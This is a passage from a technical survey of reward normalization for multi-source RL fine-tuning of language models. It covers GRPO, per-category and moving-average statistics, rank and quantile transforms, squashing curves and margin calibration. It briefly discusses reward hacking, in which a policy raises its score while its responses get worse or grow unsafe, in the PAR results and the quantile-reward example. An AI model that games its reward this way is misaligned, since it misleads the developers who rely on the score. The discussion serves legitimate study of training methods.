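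Even if every prompt contributed an equal gradient, each category's effective weight would be its share of the prompts, $w_k$. In the *GoLongRL* data, exact-match retrieval makes up 34.4% of the prompts and ranking 0.5%, so retrieval would have about 66 times the weight of ranking.

### Statistics from the current batch

The simplest way to get $\sigma_k$ is to recompute it from each batch. *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025), a report on training a language model to reason over long documents, uses the standard deviation of all rewards from the same task in the batch. Its sampler draws equal numbers of prompts from five task types, so each task's estimate uses the same number of groups.

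*AgentRL* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a system for training models that act over many steps in environments such as databases and a simulated shop, normalizes advantages across all tokens from the same task in a batch. It subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Longer responses influence both statistics more because they contain more tokens. For example, if a good response has 100 tokens with an advantage of 1 and a bad one has 300 tokens with an advantage of −1, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. The normalized advantages are 1.73 and −0.58 per token, so the two responses' total advantages are equal in size and opposite in sign.

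*VideoGen-Agent* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model to use search, simulation and video-generation tools, adopts this step and applies it after GRPO's own normalization. GRPO has already given every group with unequal scores the same spread, so the second division has little difference in scale left to correct. It mainly compensates for differences in response length and for groups in which every score is the same.

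Yu, Tong and colleagues (2026) take a less direct path in *ReCal*. They train a small model to decide which of several larger models should answer a question, and they use several rewards, including one for the answer and one for its format. The code normalizes each reward within the prompt's group and adds up the results. It then multiplies each group's advantages by

$$\tau = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{s(x)}{\bar s},\ \tau_{\min},\ \tau_{\max}\right)$$

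where $\bar s$ is the average within-prompt spread in the batch. Finally, it normalizes the advantages within each dataset.

With one reward and no clipping, these steps reduce to *GoLongRL*'s normalization. GRPO divides by $s(x)$, the multiplication cancels this, and the advantage becomes $(r_i - m(x))/\bar s$. The standard deviation of these values across a dataset is $S_k/\bar s$, so the last division gives $(r_i - m(x))/S_k$.

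### Moving averages, from PopArt to EMA-GRPO

Normalization methods that use a moving average combine information from many batches. They descend from PopArt ("Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets"), which *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) introduced. PopArt keeps running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of a network's prediction target, and trains the network on a rescaled version of that target. Whenever the estimates change, it adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions stay the same in the original units. For example, if the mean is 50 points and the standard deviation is 10, an output of 1 means 60 points. If the estimates change to 60 and 20, PopArt changes that output to 0, which still means 60 points.

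Hessel and colleagues gave each Atari game its own statistics and used them to scale both the policy's and the value function's updates. Limiting rewards to a common range is not enough. With clipped rewards, separate statistics raised the median score from 59.7% to 110.7% of human performance. They used each game's label only during training and never gave it to the policy. Likewise, a language model needs no category label for a user's prompt after training.

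GRPO has no value function to protect, so a version of PopArt for GRPO needs only the running spread. Feng and colleagues built one for *OneThinker*, their model for images and video, and called it EMA-GRPO after the exponential moving average. For each task, the code takes the average reward $\overline{R}$ and the average squared reward $\overline{R^2}$ in the current batch and updates two running averages:

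$$m_1 \leftarrow 0.99\, m_1 + 0.01\, \overline{R}, \qquad m_2 \leftarrow 0.99\, m_2 + 0.01\, \overline{R^2}$$

It then computes the task's standard deviation and the advantages:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{m_2 - m_1^2}, \qquad A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\sigma}$$

*OneThinker* prints the second average as a mean of rewards instead of squared rewards, which must be a misprint. The two means are equal when every reward is 0 or 1, but the paper's accuracy reward for image segmentation adds three terms of up to 1 each. If those rewards averaged 2, the printed formula would require the square root of $2 - 4 = -2$.

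Early in training, $\sigma$ can be far from the true value. If both averages start at zero and half of the first batch passes a 0-or-1 check, $\sigma$ is 0.07 instead of 0.5. A passing response in an evenly split group then has an advantage of 7.1 instead of 1. Feng and colleagues clip advantages to between −5 and 5 to limit such errors. Adam corrects the same problem in its running averages by dividing them by $1 - \beta^t$, where $\beta$ is the decay rate (0.99 here) and $t$ is the number of updates. The same correction would work for EMA-GRPO.

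With a decay of 0.99, a batch loses half its influence after 69 updates. EMA-GRPO divides by the total standard deviation, which over that period also includes any change in the average score. Suppose a task's scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 and their average jumps from 0.3 to 0.8. After 69 updates, the running estimate is 0.27, so the advantages are only 37% of their proper size, and the task loses weight because the policy has just improved at it. A moving average of the squared within-prompt spreads would avoid this, because changes in the average score do not affect those spreads.

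### Frozen statistics

A developer can also sample responses from the starting model, compute $\sigma_k$ once for each category and keep it for the whole run. The objective is then a fixed weighted sum of average scores, so totals from different points in the run can be compared. With batch or moving statistics, the weights change as the policy changes, and a higher total may come from a smaller divisor. Frozen statistics also add no noise during training, and the reference sample can include as many prompts from a rare category as the developer can find.

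### Results in training runs

Two published comparisons come close to isolating the divisor. Both favour per-category normalization, but neither involves a trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness.

Feng and colleagues trained versions of *OneThinker* with three algorithms. The first row of the table shows the model before reinforcement learning, and higher scores are better.

| Training | Question answering | Temporal grounding | Spatial grounding | Spatio-temporal grounding | Tracking | Segmentation |
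|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 67.0 | 31.8 | 87.8 | 27.1 | 48.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 67.2 | 46.9 | 86.5 | 34.5 | 65.5 | 62.3 |
| Dr. GRPO | 67.6 | 46.3 | 88.2 | 34.0 | 67.8 | 61.2 |
| EMA-GRPO | 69.8 | 49.7 | 89.2 | 38.1 | 73.0 | 64.2 |

Grounding means finding the moment or region that a description refers to. EMA-GRPO beat the better of the other two algorithms on all six tasks, by 1.0 to 5.2 points. The comparison gives one score per task, without uncertainty intervals. The full training process took about 10 days on 32 GPUs.

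These results fit less well with Feng and colleagues' view that Dr. GRPO gives too little weight to tasks with small-range rewards. The tracking reward, which measures the overlap between predicted and true boxes, has a small range, yet Dr. GRPO scored 2.3 points higher than GRPO on tracking. It did worse than GRPO on segmentation, whose rewards have a wider range. This is not the pattern their view predicts, although the comparison is also affected by GRPO's own imbalance among prompts within a task.

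*QwenLong-L1.5* added one change at a time to a 4-billion-parameter model. The table shows the average over six benchmarks and the score on one of them, MRCR, which tests retrieval from long texts.

| Training | Average | MRCR |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 56.07 | 40.90 |
| Equal sampling of tasks | 56.86 | 51.66 |
| Equal sampling, batch-wide standard deviation | 57.45 | 48.43 |
| Equal sampling, per-task standard deviation | 58.62 | 53.23 |

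With equal sampling, dividing by the task's standard deviation scored 1.8 points higher than dividing by the prompt's and 1.2 points higher than dividing by the whole batch's. The developers highlight the improvement on MRCR, where the reward gives partial credit. Equal sampling added 10.8 points there, and dividing by the task's standard deviation added another 1.6.

They also report more stable training and less growth in response length. They attribute this partly to the per-task standard deviation usually being larger than the per-prompt one, which keeps updates from becoming too large. That benefit would come from smaller advantages overall, not from better balance between tasks.

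### Results that mix several changes

*GoLongRL* combines its normalization with a second step that adjusts advantages for difficulty, and calls the combination TMN-Reweight. To estimate difficulty, the code blends the prompt's average score with the task's average and counts the share $\hat p$ of responses above the result:

$$\tilde\mu = \alpha\, m(x) + (1-\alpha)\, \mu_k, \qquad w = e^{\,0.5 - \hat p}$$

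Here $\mu_k$ is the task's average score in the batch. The code multiplies positive advantages by $w$ and divides negative ones by it. If one response in eight beats the threshold, $w$ is 1.45, so a rare success gets 45% more weight and failures get 31% less. On easy prompts, $w$ is below 1, so successes get less weight and failures get more.

This step has little effect on the balance between tasks. Before the adjustment, the positive and negative advantages in a group have totals of equal magnitude, so the adjustment multiplies the mean absolute advantage by $(w + 1/w)/2$, which is never more than 1.13.

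The combination raised the average over six benchmarks from 62.2 with GRPO to 63.0. CorpusQA, which requires combining information from many documents, rose by 4.5 points, while MRCR fell by 2.0. GRPO also did better on three harder tests with inputs longer than 128,000 tokens. The choice of dataset made a much larger difference than the choice of algorithm. With plain GRPO, training on the *GoLongRL* dataset gave an average 6.1 points higher than training on the *QwenLong-L1.5* dataset.

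No run used the normalization without the reweighting, so the 0.8-point gain could have come from either. The developers varied $\alpha$, but no value turns the reweighting off. The average was 61.3 at $\alpha = 0$, 62.9 at 0.5, 63.0 at 0.8 and 61.5 at 1. The method did worse than plain GRPO at both extremes, and the range of 1.7 points is about twice the reported gain. Making advantages more even across tasks therefore did not guarantee a better model.

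The *AgentRL* comparison is ambiguous for another reason, which is that its components may have been removed cumulatively or separately. The full system succeeded on 65.0% of tasks on average. The results then list 60.7% with cross-policy sampling removed, in which an older copy of the model chooses some of the actions, and 59.4% with task normalization removed. Normalization accounts for 1.3 points if the removals are cumulative and 5.6 if they are separate. Zhang and colleagues also report that the model learned the tasks at different rates without normalization.

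In *ReCal*, the share of exactly correct answers averaged 45.6% without the last two steps and 48.1% with them. Yu and colleagues removed both steps together, so the separate effect of normalizing within each dataset is unknown.

Shared models trained with normalization by category have also scored nearly as well as specialists. One *AgentRL* model trained on five tasks averaged 67.7%, against 67.8% for the best of five single-task models on each task. In *VideoGen-Agent*, the shared model scored 75.6 and six specialists averaged 76.3. Neither comparison includes a shared model trained without the normalization, so the shared models might have scored just as well without it.

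### Rare categories

Batch statistics become unreliable when a category has few prompts in each batch. The *GoLongRL* dataset has 120 ranking prompts among 22,965, and each batch contains 128 prompts. With uniform sampling, 51% of batches would contain no ranking prompts, and 70% of the rest would contain exactly one.

If a category has only one prompt in the batch, the root mean square over the category is that prompt's own spread, and the method reduces to GRPO. A near-tie between two rankings would then get as much weight as a large difference. With two or three prompts, the divisor still depends heavily on which prompts are in the batch, so the same difference in score can have different effects from one update to the next. *VideoGen-Agent* has a similar limitation because it divides batches of 10 prompts among six categories.

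A moving average helps only if the run is long enough. The smaller *GoLongRL* models trained on 8,000 prompts, or about 63 batches per pass. If ranking prompts appeared in 49% of those batches, their statistics would receive about 30 updates. With EMA-GRPO's decay of 0.99, the starting value would still make up 74% of the average after one pass. A developer could use a faster decay for rare categories or compute the starting value from a large reference sample.

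Equal sampling, as in *QwenLong-L1.5* and *AgentRL*, gives every category enough prompts for a stable estimate, but it also changes how much each category counts in training. Sampling the nine tasks in *GoLongRL* equally would raise ranking's share of the prompts from 0.5% to 11% and repeat the same 120 prompts many times. Multiplying a category's advantages by its original share divided by its new share removes the extra weight while keeping the better estimate.

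### Finished categories

When the policy has little left to learn in a category, the scores bunch together and $\sigma_k$ shrinks. Normalizing with batch or moving statistics then scales the remaining differences back up. In the running example, the within-prompt spread of safety scores fell from 0.1 to 0.012 as the average score rose from 0.80 to 0.98. If random classifier error has a standard deviation of 0.01 throughout, it accounts for 1% of the within-prompt variance at the start and 69% at the end. Per-category normalization keeps safety's effective weight at 50% throughout, so much of the later push towards higher safety scores would come from classifier error.

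GRPO has a similar problem with individual prompts, but per-category normalization is less affected as long as some prompts produce real differences in reward. Suppose 95% of the safety prompts have a spread of 0.01 and the other 5% have a spread of 0.3. Dividing by the root mean square, 0.068, changes the spreads to 0.15 and 4.4, so the nearly tied prompts account for only 2% of the squared advantage. Under GRPO they would account for 95%. Per-category normalization fails when almost every prompt in the category is nearly tied.

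A second normalization after GRPO can also magnify the few nonzero advantages left in a category the policy has nearly mastered. If the policy passes a rule check 98% of the time, about 85% of groups of eight responses contain only passes, so their advantages are all zero. Those zeros lower the category's standard deviation to about 0.39, and dividing by it makes the advantages in the other groups 2.6 times as large. This is useful if the remaining failures are real mistakes, but harmful if they are errors in the answer key.

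*Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related objection that *AgentRL*'s method equalizes gradient scale but does not account for how far the policy has progressed on each task or how much it is still exploring.

A simple safeguard is to set a minimum value for the divisor. With a minimum of 0.05, the late safety spread of 0.012 would become 0.24 after division, and safety's effective weight would be 19% instead of 50%. The constants that implementations add to prevent division by zero are usually too small to have this effect. A useful minimum depends on how large a difference must be to matter on that source's scale, so the developer still needs to know something about the source.

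### Frozen statistics that go stale

Freezing the statistics avoids magnifying the noise in a finished category. If the developer fixed the safety divisor at 0.1, the late spread of 0.012 would become 0.12, and safety's effective weight would fall to about 11%, still above the 0.6% it would have with raw scores.

The greater danger is a divisor that is too small. Suppose the starting model almost always answers harmful requests and has an average safety score of 0.05. The within-prompt spread is then about 0.030, and the developer fixes the divisor at that value. When the average reaches 0.50, the spread has grown to 0.156, which is 5.2 times the divisor. If the helpfulness spread has not changed, safety's effective weight has risen from 50% to 84% without the developer choosing to raise it. At an average of 0.98, it would fall to 29%.

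Replacing a reward source can immediately make a frozen divisor wrong. The two Skywork releases that Christian and colleagues tested differed in scale by a factor of 3.4. If the spreads on real prompts differed as much, a developer who switched from the first release to the second and kept the old divisor would cut that category's advantages to 29% of their previous size. The developer could catch both problems by recomputing the statistics on the same reference prompts after each replacement and at a few checkpoints during the run. Each recalculation also changes the objective, so the developer would need to restart any comparison of total reward from that point.

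## Rank transforms and squashing functions

Pooled whitening, GRPO and per-category normalization all subtract one number from the scores and divide by another. These steps can correct a difference in shift or scale, but not in shape. For any three scores,

$$\frac{(r_1-a)/b-(r_2-a)/b}{(r_2-a)/b-(r_3-a)/b}=\frac{r_1-r_2}{r_2-r_3}$$

so the relative sizes of the gaps between responses stay the same. Two sources can therefore have advantages with the same mean and standard deviation but distribute them very differently. If one response in eight passes a rule check, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65 and gives each of the others −0.38, so one response accounts for seven eighths of the group's squared advantage. A reward model whose scores follow a bell curve spreads its push over many more responses.

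Changing the shape of a score distribution requires a nonlinear mapping. A *rank transform* replaces each score with its rank among the others, or with its position in a reference distribution. A *squashing function* keeps some information about the size of each score but flattens out at one or both ends.

### Ranks and quantiles

Suppose a helpfulness model scores five responses to a prompt, and one score is far above the rest. The table compares the responses' z-scores, which GRPO uses as advantages, with advantages computed from their ranks in two ways.

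| Response | Score | Z-score | Evenly spaced ranks | Ranks mapped to a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.71 | −2 | −1.28 |
| B | 2 | −0.57 | −1 | −0.52 |
| C | 3 | −0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | −0.28 | 1 | 0.52 |
| E | 20 | 1.98 | 2 | 1.28 |

D is the second-best response, but its z-score is negative because E's high score raises the average. If E had scored 5, D's z-score would have been 0.71 and the rank columns would have been the same.

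Ranks are unaffected by any strictly increasing change to the source's scale. If $g$ is such a change, then

$$r_i > r_j \iff g(r_i) > g(r_j)$$

so each response still beats exactly the same other responses and keeps its rank. Shifting, stretching and converting probabilities to log-odds are all changes of this kind. The function $g$ can also differ from prompt to prompt, so ranks remove the arbitrary amount $C(x)$ in a reward model's scores.

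Ranks within a group compare the policy's responses with one another. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) instead compares each response with what the starting model would have written. Its reward is the probability that a response $y'$ from the starting model scores no higher than $y$:

$$q(x,y) = \Pr_{y' \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y') \le r(x,y)\,\big]$$

*InfAlign* uses the same kind of mapping and proves that it, too, is unaffected by increasing transformations of the reward. If the scores are continuous, the starting model's quantile rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 on every prompt, whatever the reward source. Every category therefore starts with a within-prompt standard deviation of 0.29.

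This also evens out the KL penalty. With $\beta = 0.5$, no pair's odds can change by a factor of more than $e^{1/\beta} = 7.4$, compared with 2,981 for the two wedding toasts under raw scores. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* uses the even spread to calculate the constant that makes the optimal policy's probabilities add up to 1. This constant is $\beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)$, or 3.19 here. In every category, the best response to a prompt therefore becomes about 2.3 times as likely as it was at the start.

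The drawback is saturation. If a developer estimates the quantiles from 64 responses by the starting model, any response that beats all 64 gets a reward of 1. Once the policy routinely beats all 64, the reward no longer distinguishes among its responses. Ranks within a group don't saturate, but they give a full range of advantages even to responses that are almost equally good.

### Training on ranks

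Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, replaced GRPO's advantages with evenly spaced ones. If $\rho_i$ is the response's rank, with 1 for the best, its advantage is

$$A_i = 2 - \frac{4(\rho_i - 1)}{G-1}$$

They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on summarization, chat and instruction following, using eight responses per prompt, and used GPT-5 to judge their outputs against those of GRPO-trained models at the same training steps. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the rank-trained version won 52% to 61% of summarization comparisons and 46% to 59% of chat comparisons, depending on the checkpoint and sampling temperature. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the advantage in summarization had largely disappeared by the end of training, with win rates of 49% to 54%.

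Training on ranks also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. Some of this speed may come from larger advantages. With eight responses, the mean squared advantage is 1.71, compared with 1 for GRPO, and Choi and colleagues found that the policy trained on ranks moved away from the starting model faster. Each run used a single reward model, so the experiments test whether the size of a score is useful within one source, but not whether ranks balance rewards from several sources.

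*Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* proposes a method called TACE for tasks whose rewards have different distributions. TACE sorts the scores in a group of $N$ responses and maps each rank to a point on the standard bell curve:

$$A_i = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{rank}_i - \tfrac12}{N}\right)$$

Rank 1 is the lowest score, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into the number of standard deviations from the mean, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. In a group of eight, the largest possible advantage is 1.53, compared with 2.65 under GRPO. A second stage gives some tokens in a response more credit than others while keeping the average the same.

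The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that handles images and text, on problems that a smaller model had failed four times. The table shows accuracy on five tests of reasoning about images.

| Training | MMMU | MathVista | MathVision | ZeroBench | WeMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4 | 73.8 | 47.4 | 19.8 | 54.1 |
| GRPO | 65.1 | 76.2 | 48.8 | 22.6 | 56.6 |
| Rank stage only | 65.3 | 77.6 | 52.8 | – | – |
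| Token stage only | 64.2 | 76.2 | 50.5 | – | – |
| Both stages (TACE) | 68.7 | 80.6 | 56.6 | 18.9 | 45.6 |

The rank stage alone beat GRPO by 0.2, 1.4 and 3.9 points, although the GRPO figures come from another paper's runs. With both stages, the model did much better on the first three tests but fell below its starting point on the other two, by 8.5 points on WeMath. The researchers did not test the stages separately on those two tests, so either stage could have caused the drops. When they repeated a short continuation of the training three times, changing only the random seed, accuracy on a sample of 262 WeMath questions varied by 4.2 points, which is more than the rank stage gained on any test.

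### Ties and small groups

Rank transforms need a rule for equal scores. If a judge gives eight essays the same score and the code breaks the ties by position in the batch, evenly spaced ranks give them arbitrary advantages from −2 to 2. Averaging the advantages of tied responses gives each essay zero instead.

Ties also limit TACE, which guarantees equal advantage distributions only if scores are continuous, and rule checks don't produce continuous scores. Under its formula for pass-or-fail rewards, a group with four passes and four failures has advantages of ±0.67. A group with eight distinct reward-model scores has a root mean square advantage of 0.92, so prompts scored by the reward model would get about 37% more weight in training. GRPO would give both groups a root mean square advantage of 1. A developer mixing rule checks with reward models would therefore need a further correction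 after TACE.

Ranks contain little information in small groups. With two responses, both ranks and z-scores show only which one scored higher. Quantile estimates are also noisy in small groups. For a response at the true median, the standard error is 0.18 with eight reference responses and 0.06 with 64. In TACE's short runs with groups of 4, 8 and 16, the differences were too small relative to the variation between seeds to identify a best size.

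### Logistic curves

Su, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *MedGRPO*, used a squashing function to train a model on medical videos from several datasets. Difficulty varied widely. When the model had to locate surgical instruments, its median overlap with the correct region was about 0.5 on one dataset and 0.12 on another. For each combination of dataset and task, they measured the median $p_{50}$ and the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the scores) before reinforcement learning. They then replaced each score $x$ with

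$$r' = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-3\,(x - p_{50})/\mathrm{IQR}\big)}$$

A response with the median score gets 0.5 in every dataset and task. If the scores are symmetric, responses at the 25th and 75th percentiles get 0.18 and 0.82. Extreme scores approach 0 or 1, so they cannot dominate the scale as they do in min-max scaling, which maps the lowest and highest scores to 0 and 1.

The table compares training with and without this step. Values in the first three rows range from 0 to 1, and those in the last two range from 1 to 5.

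| Task | Before reinforcement learning | With normalization | Without normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating instruments | 0.177 | 0.202 | 0.010 |
| Timing actions | 0.142 | 0.216 | 0.004 |
| Assessing surgical safety | 0.894 | 0.896 | 0.020 |
| Summarizing videos | 3.60 | 4.18 | 3.81 |
| Describing regions | 2.76 | 3.44 | 3.47 |

Without normalization, three abilities collapsed, while the two captioning tasks still improved. Su, Choudhuri and colleagues attribute the collapse to easy datasets earning consistently higher rewards. However, they trained with GRPO, which cancels the effect of a higher average reward or a wider reward scale. It also cancels the benefit of giving every median response a reward of 0.5.

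The curve must have helped by changing the relative scores within groups. One possible reason is that it makes the penalty for badly formatted answers, which multiplies the reward by 0.4, work even when the raw overlap is zero. Without the curve, such an answer gets a reward of zero whether or not its format is valid. The logistic curve gives it a small positive reward, so a well-formatted wrong answer scores higher than a badly formatted one. The published ablation does not test this explanation.

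Su, Choudhuri and colleagues also found that changing the constant from 3 to 2 or 4 barely affected the distribution of rewards for locating instruments. They don't show whether the choice also has little effect on the performance of trained models.

### The log-sigmoid transform

Wang and colleagues derived a squashing function in 2024 from a definition of what training should achieve. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a reference answer, such as a stock refusal. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is

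$$P(\text{good} \mid x,y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big)$$

where $r_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ is the reference answer's score. The trained policy should favour responses in proportion to some power of this probability:

$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; P(\text{good} \mid x,y)^{1/\beta}$$

Training on a reward $u$ with a KL penalty leads to a policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(u/\beta)$. The two match if

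$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big)$$

This curve is nearly a straight line with slope 1 far below the reference and nearly flat far above it. Suppose one response has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance. With $\beta = 1$, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second over the first by 10, while training on transformed scores multiplies them by 1.01.

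When several reward models score the same response, the transformed scores can simply be added. If the judgements are independent once the prompt and response are fixed, the probability that a response is good in every respect is the product of the separate probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

$$\log P(\text{all good}) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i - r_{i,\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

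The sum therefore behaves like a logical AND. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of being good on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw log-odds both sum to 4.39, so a simple sum would score them equally. The probabilities of being good on both are 81% and 45%, and with $\beta = 1$ the transform favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

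Wang and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, which contain 44,000 and 42,000 comparisons. They trained a 220-million-parameter reward model for each aim, then trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO for 20,000 steps, using only helpfulness prompts. The baseline was a weighted sum of the raw scores, using the best of nine weightings, which gave helpfulness 60% of the weight. A response won if a larger evaluator scored it above the starting model's median on both aims. Responses from the policy trained on the transformed sum won more often at every level of KL divergence, and the lead was much larger when the policy had moved far from the starting model. The paper shows these results as curves and gives no single summary figure.

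Both parts of the transform were necessary. In a test on helpfulness alone, subtracting the reference score without applying the curve did not change the results, and applying the curve with a fixed reference of zero made them worse.

With routing, only one source scores each response, so the AND property doesn't apply, but the curve still affects the balance between sources. A safety classifier already estimates the probability that a response is good, so its transformed score is the log of that probability. The replies about a neighbour's lock, which scored 0.7 and 0.9, end up 0.25 apart. If the reference score for the wedding toasts is 3, the toasts that scored 1 and 5 end up 2.0 apart. The ratio between the gaps falls from 20 to 8, so the transform reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it.

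The choice of reference also implicitly weights the categories. The slope of the curve is $\sigma(r_{\mathrm{ref}} - r)$, which is 0.5 at the reference and 0.12 for a response two points above it. Setting a low reference for one category therefore makes its rewards saturate early and shifts training towards the others. Dividing by each group's standard deviation afterwards, as GRPO does, would undo much of this. When every response to a prompt is far above the reference, the transform leaves only tiny differences between them, and the division scales those differences back up.

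### Later squashing functions

The log-sigmoid transform has an upper limit but no lower one. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that rewards should have both limits, partly because very large rewards make PPO's value function hard to train. Their method, PAR, uses $\sigma(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}})$ without the logarithm. They trained versions of Gemma2-2B with one reward model and measured how often a judge preferred each version to the model before reinforcement learning, adjusting for length.

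| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Mean subtracted, divided by standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Lowest and highest scores mapped to 0 and 1 | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

The near-zero rates reflect reward hacking, in which the score keeps rising while the responses get worse. PAR did best, but a linear mapping came within four points of it, so the shape of the mapping may explain less of the result than the scale of its output does. Mapping scores to between 0 and 1 usually gives them a much smaller spread than dividing by their standard deviation, so the same KL penalty becomes relatively stronger. In a separate test by Fu and colleagues, raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. PAR made less difference under GRPO, which has no value function to destabilize.

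Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrowed a curve from economics, where an extra loaf of bread is worth more to a hungry person than to a well-fed one. They set a threshold $\tau$ for an acceptable score, a slope $b$ below it and a curvature $\gamma$ above it:

$$u(r) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{(r-\tau+1)^{1-\gamma} - 1}{1-\gamma} & r > \tau \\[2mm] b\,(r-\tau) & r \le \tau \end{cases}$$

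At $\gamma = 1$, the upper part becomes $\log(r - \tau + 1)$. They trained Gemma 2B on the sum of a helpfulness score and a transformed harmlessness score, with $b = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\tau = 0$. Against a model trained on the untransformed sum, it won 75% of harmlessness comparisons and 52% of helpfulness comparisons, excluding ties. Changing $b$ to 1 raised the harmlessness win rate to 88% but cut the helpfulness win rate to 7%, because the model began giving evasive answers.

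Results in the paper's appendix cast doubt on the main result. With $\gamma = 0$ and $b = 1$, the formula reduces to $r - \tau$, which only shifts the reward by a constant and leaves the training objective unchanged. Two of the runs that transformed the helpfulness score used these settings. The run with $\tau = -3$ had test-set win rates of 75% for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness, the same as in the main result, while the run with $\tau = -5$ had 47% and 57%. Random variation between runs, or the constant's effect on the learned value function, could therefore explain the whole improvement.

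### The loss of severity

The main objection to ranks is that they discard the distance between good and bad responses. Suppose a safety classifier scores five replies to a harmful request: four refusals, the last of them slightly curt, and one dangerous answer.

| Reply | Score | Z-score | Evenly spaced ranks | Logarithm of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal 1 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 2 | −0.02 |
| Refusal 2 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 1 | −0.03 |
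| Refusal 3 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0 | −0.04 |
| Curt refusal | 0.95 | 0.46 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Dangerous answer | 0.05 | −2.00 | −2 | −3.00 |

Ranks place the curt refusal one step above the dangerous answer, just as they place the first refusal one step above the second. The update also makes the curt refusal less likely, even though it is safe. Z-scores keep the dangerous answer far from the rest of its group, but they too lose differences in severity between prompts.

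Quantile rewards can make the trade-off worse. If these five replies were the reference sample, improving a reply from 0.95 to 0.98 would raise its reward from 0.4 to 1.0, while replacing a 0.95 reply with a dangerous one would lower it from 0.4 to 0.2. A policy could therefore raise its total reward by slightly improving one refusal even if two others became dangerous.

Defenders of ranks reply that the distances between scores were never reliable. Choi and colleagues argue that because reward models learn from comparisons, they rank responses better than they estimate the gaps between them. *Diverging Preferences* supports this, finding that reward models gave similar margins to pairs on which annotators disagreed and pairs on which they agreed. In the first example, E's score of 20 might reflect a quirk of the reward model, and GRPO would then push down a good response because of it.

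But the order of responses with close scores can also be unreliable. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, warns that when a reward model puts two responses in the wrong order, the update misleads the policy. Ranks amplify such mistakes when scores are close. If the classifier's random error has a standard deviation of 0.01, it will reverse two refusals that truly differ by 0.01 about 24% of the time. Each reversal moves both replies by a full step under ranks, but by 0.03 under the z-scores in the table.

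The objection is strongest when a large gap in the score reliably marks a serious failure. This can often be true of a safety classifier trained on individual labels, although its score measures how likely a response is to be unsafe, not how much harm it would do. Instructions for picking a lock and for making a nerve agent could both score 0.05. Ranks are easier to justify for a helpfulness model with poorly calibrated margins, on prompts where even the worst response does little damage.

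A developer can use ranks for helpfulness and the logarithm of the classifier's score for safety. The last column of the table shows that the logarithm keeps the dangerous answer far below the others and nearly removes the differences among the refusals. The two categories would then have different spreads again, and the developer would have to correct the difference with a divisor or an explicit weight.

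## Margin calibration

Rank transforms discard the size of a margin, partly because reward models may not estimate it well. *Margin calibration* keeps the size and tries to correct it, so that a margin of one unit means the same thing whichever source produced it. The usual standard comes from the Bradley–Terry model. A source is calibrated if, in every category $k$ and for every margin $m$,

$$P\big(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = m,\ \text{category } k\big) = \sigma(m)$$

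A margin of 2 then means an 88% win rate for refusals and wedding toasts alike.

The condition has to hold within each category. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) shows that errors in one group can cancel errors in another when a test pools their predictions. If responses with a margin of 2 win 95% of comparisons on harmful requests and 81% on ordinary ones, they win 88% in an equal mixture of the two. That is the expected rate for a margin of 2, so a test on the mixture detects no error. The paper also reports that reward models' calibration correlated strongly but imperfectly with their accuracy, so the most accurate model is not always the best calibrated.

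Developers adjust margins while training the reward model, after training it, or while training the policy. Adjusting them while training the reward model can make a source's margins less calibrated.

### Margin terms in the reward model's loss

Llama 2's annotators chose the better of two responses and also rated how much better it was. Touvron and colleagues added this rating to the loss for their reward models:

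$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) - \mu\big)$$

The term $\mu$ is larger for clearer preferences, which pushes the model to score very different responses further apart. They tested two sets of values on the helpfulness model:

| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small $\mu$ | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | – |
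| Large $\mu$ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Accuracy without $\mu$ | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Accuracy with small $\mu$ | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
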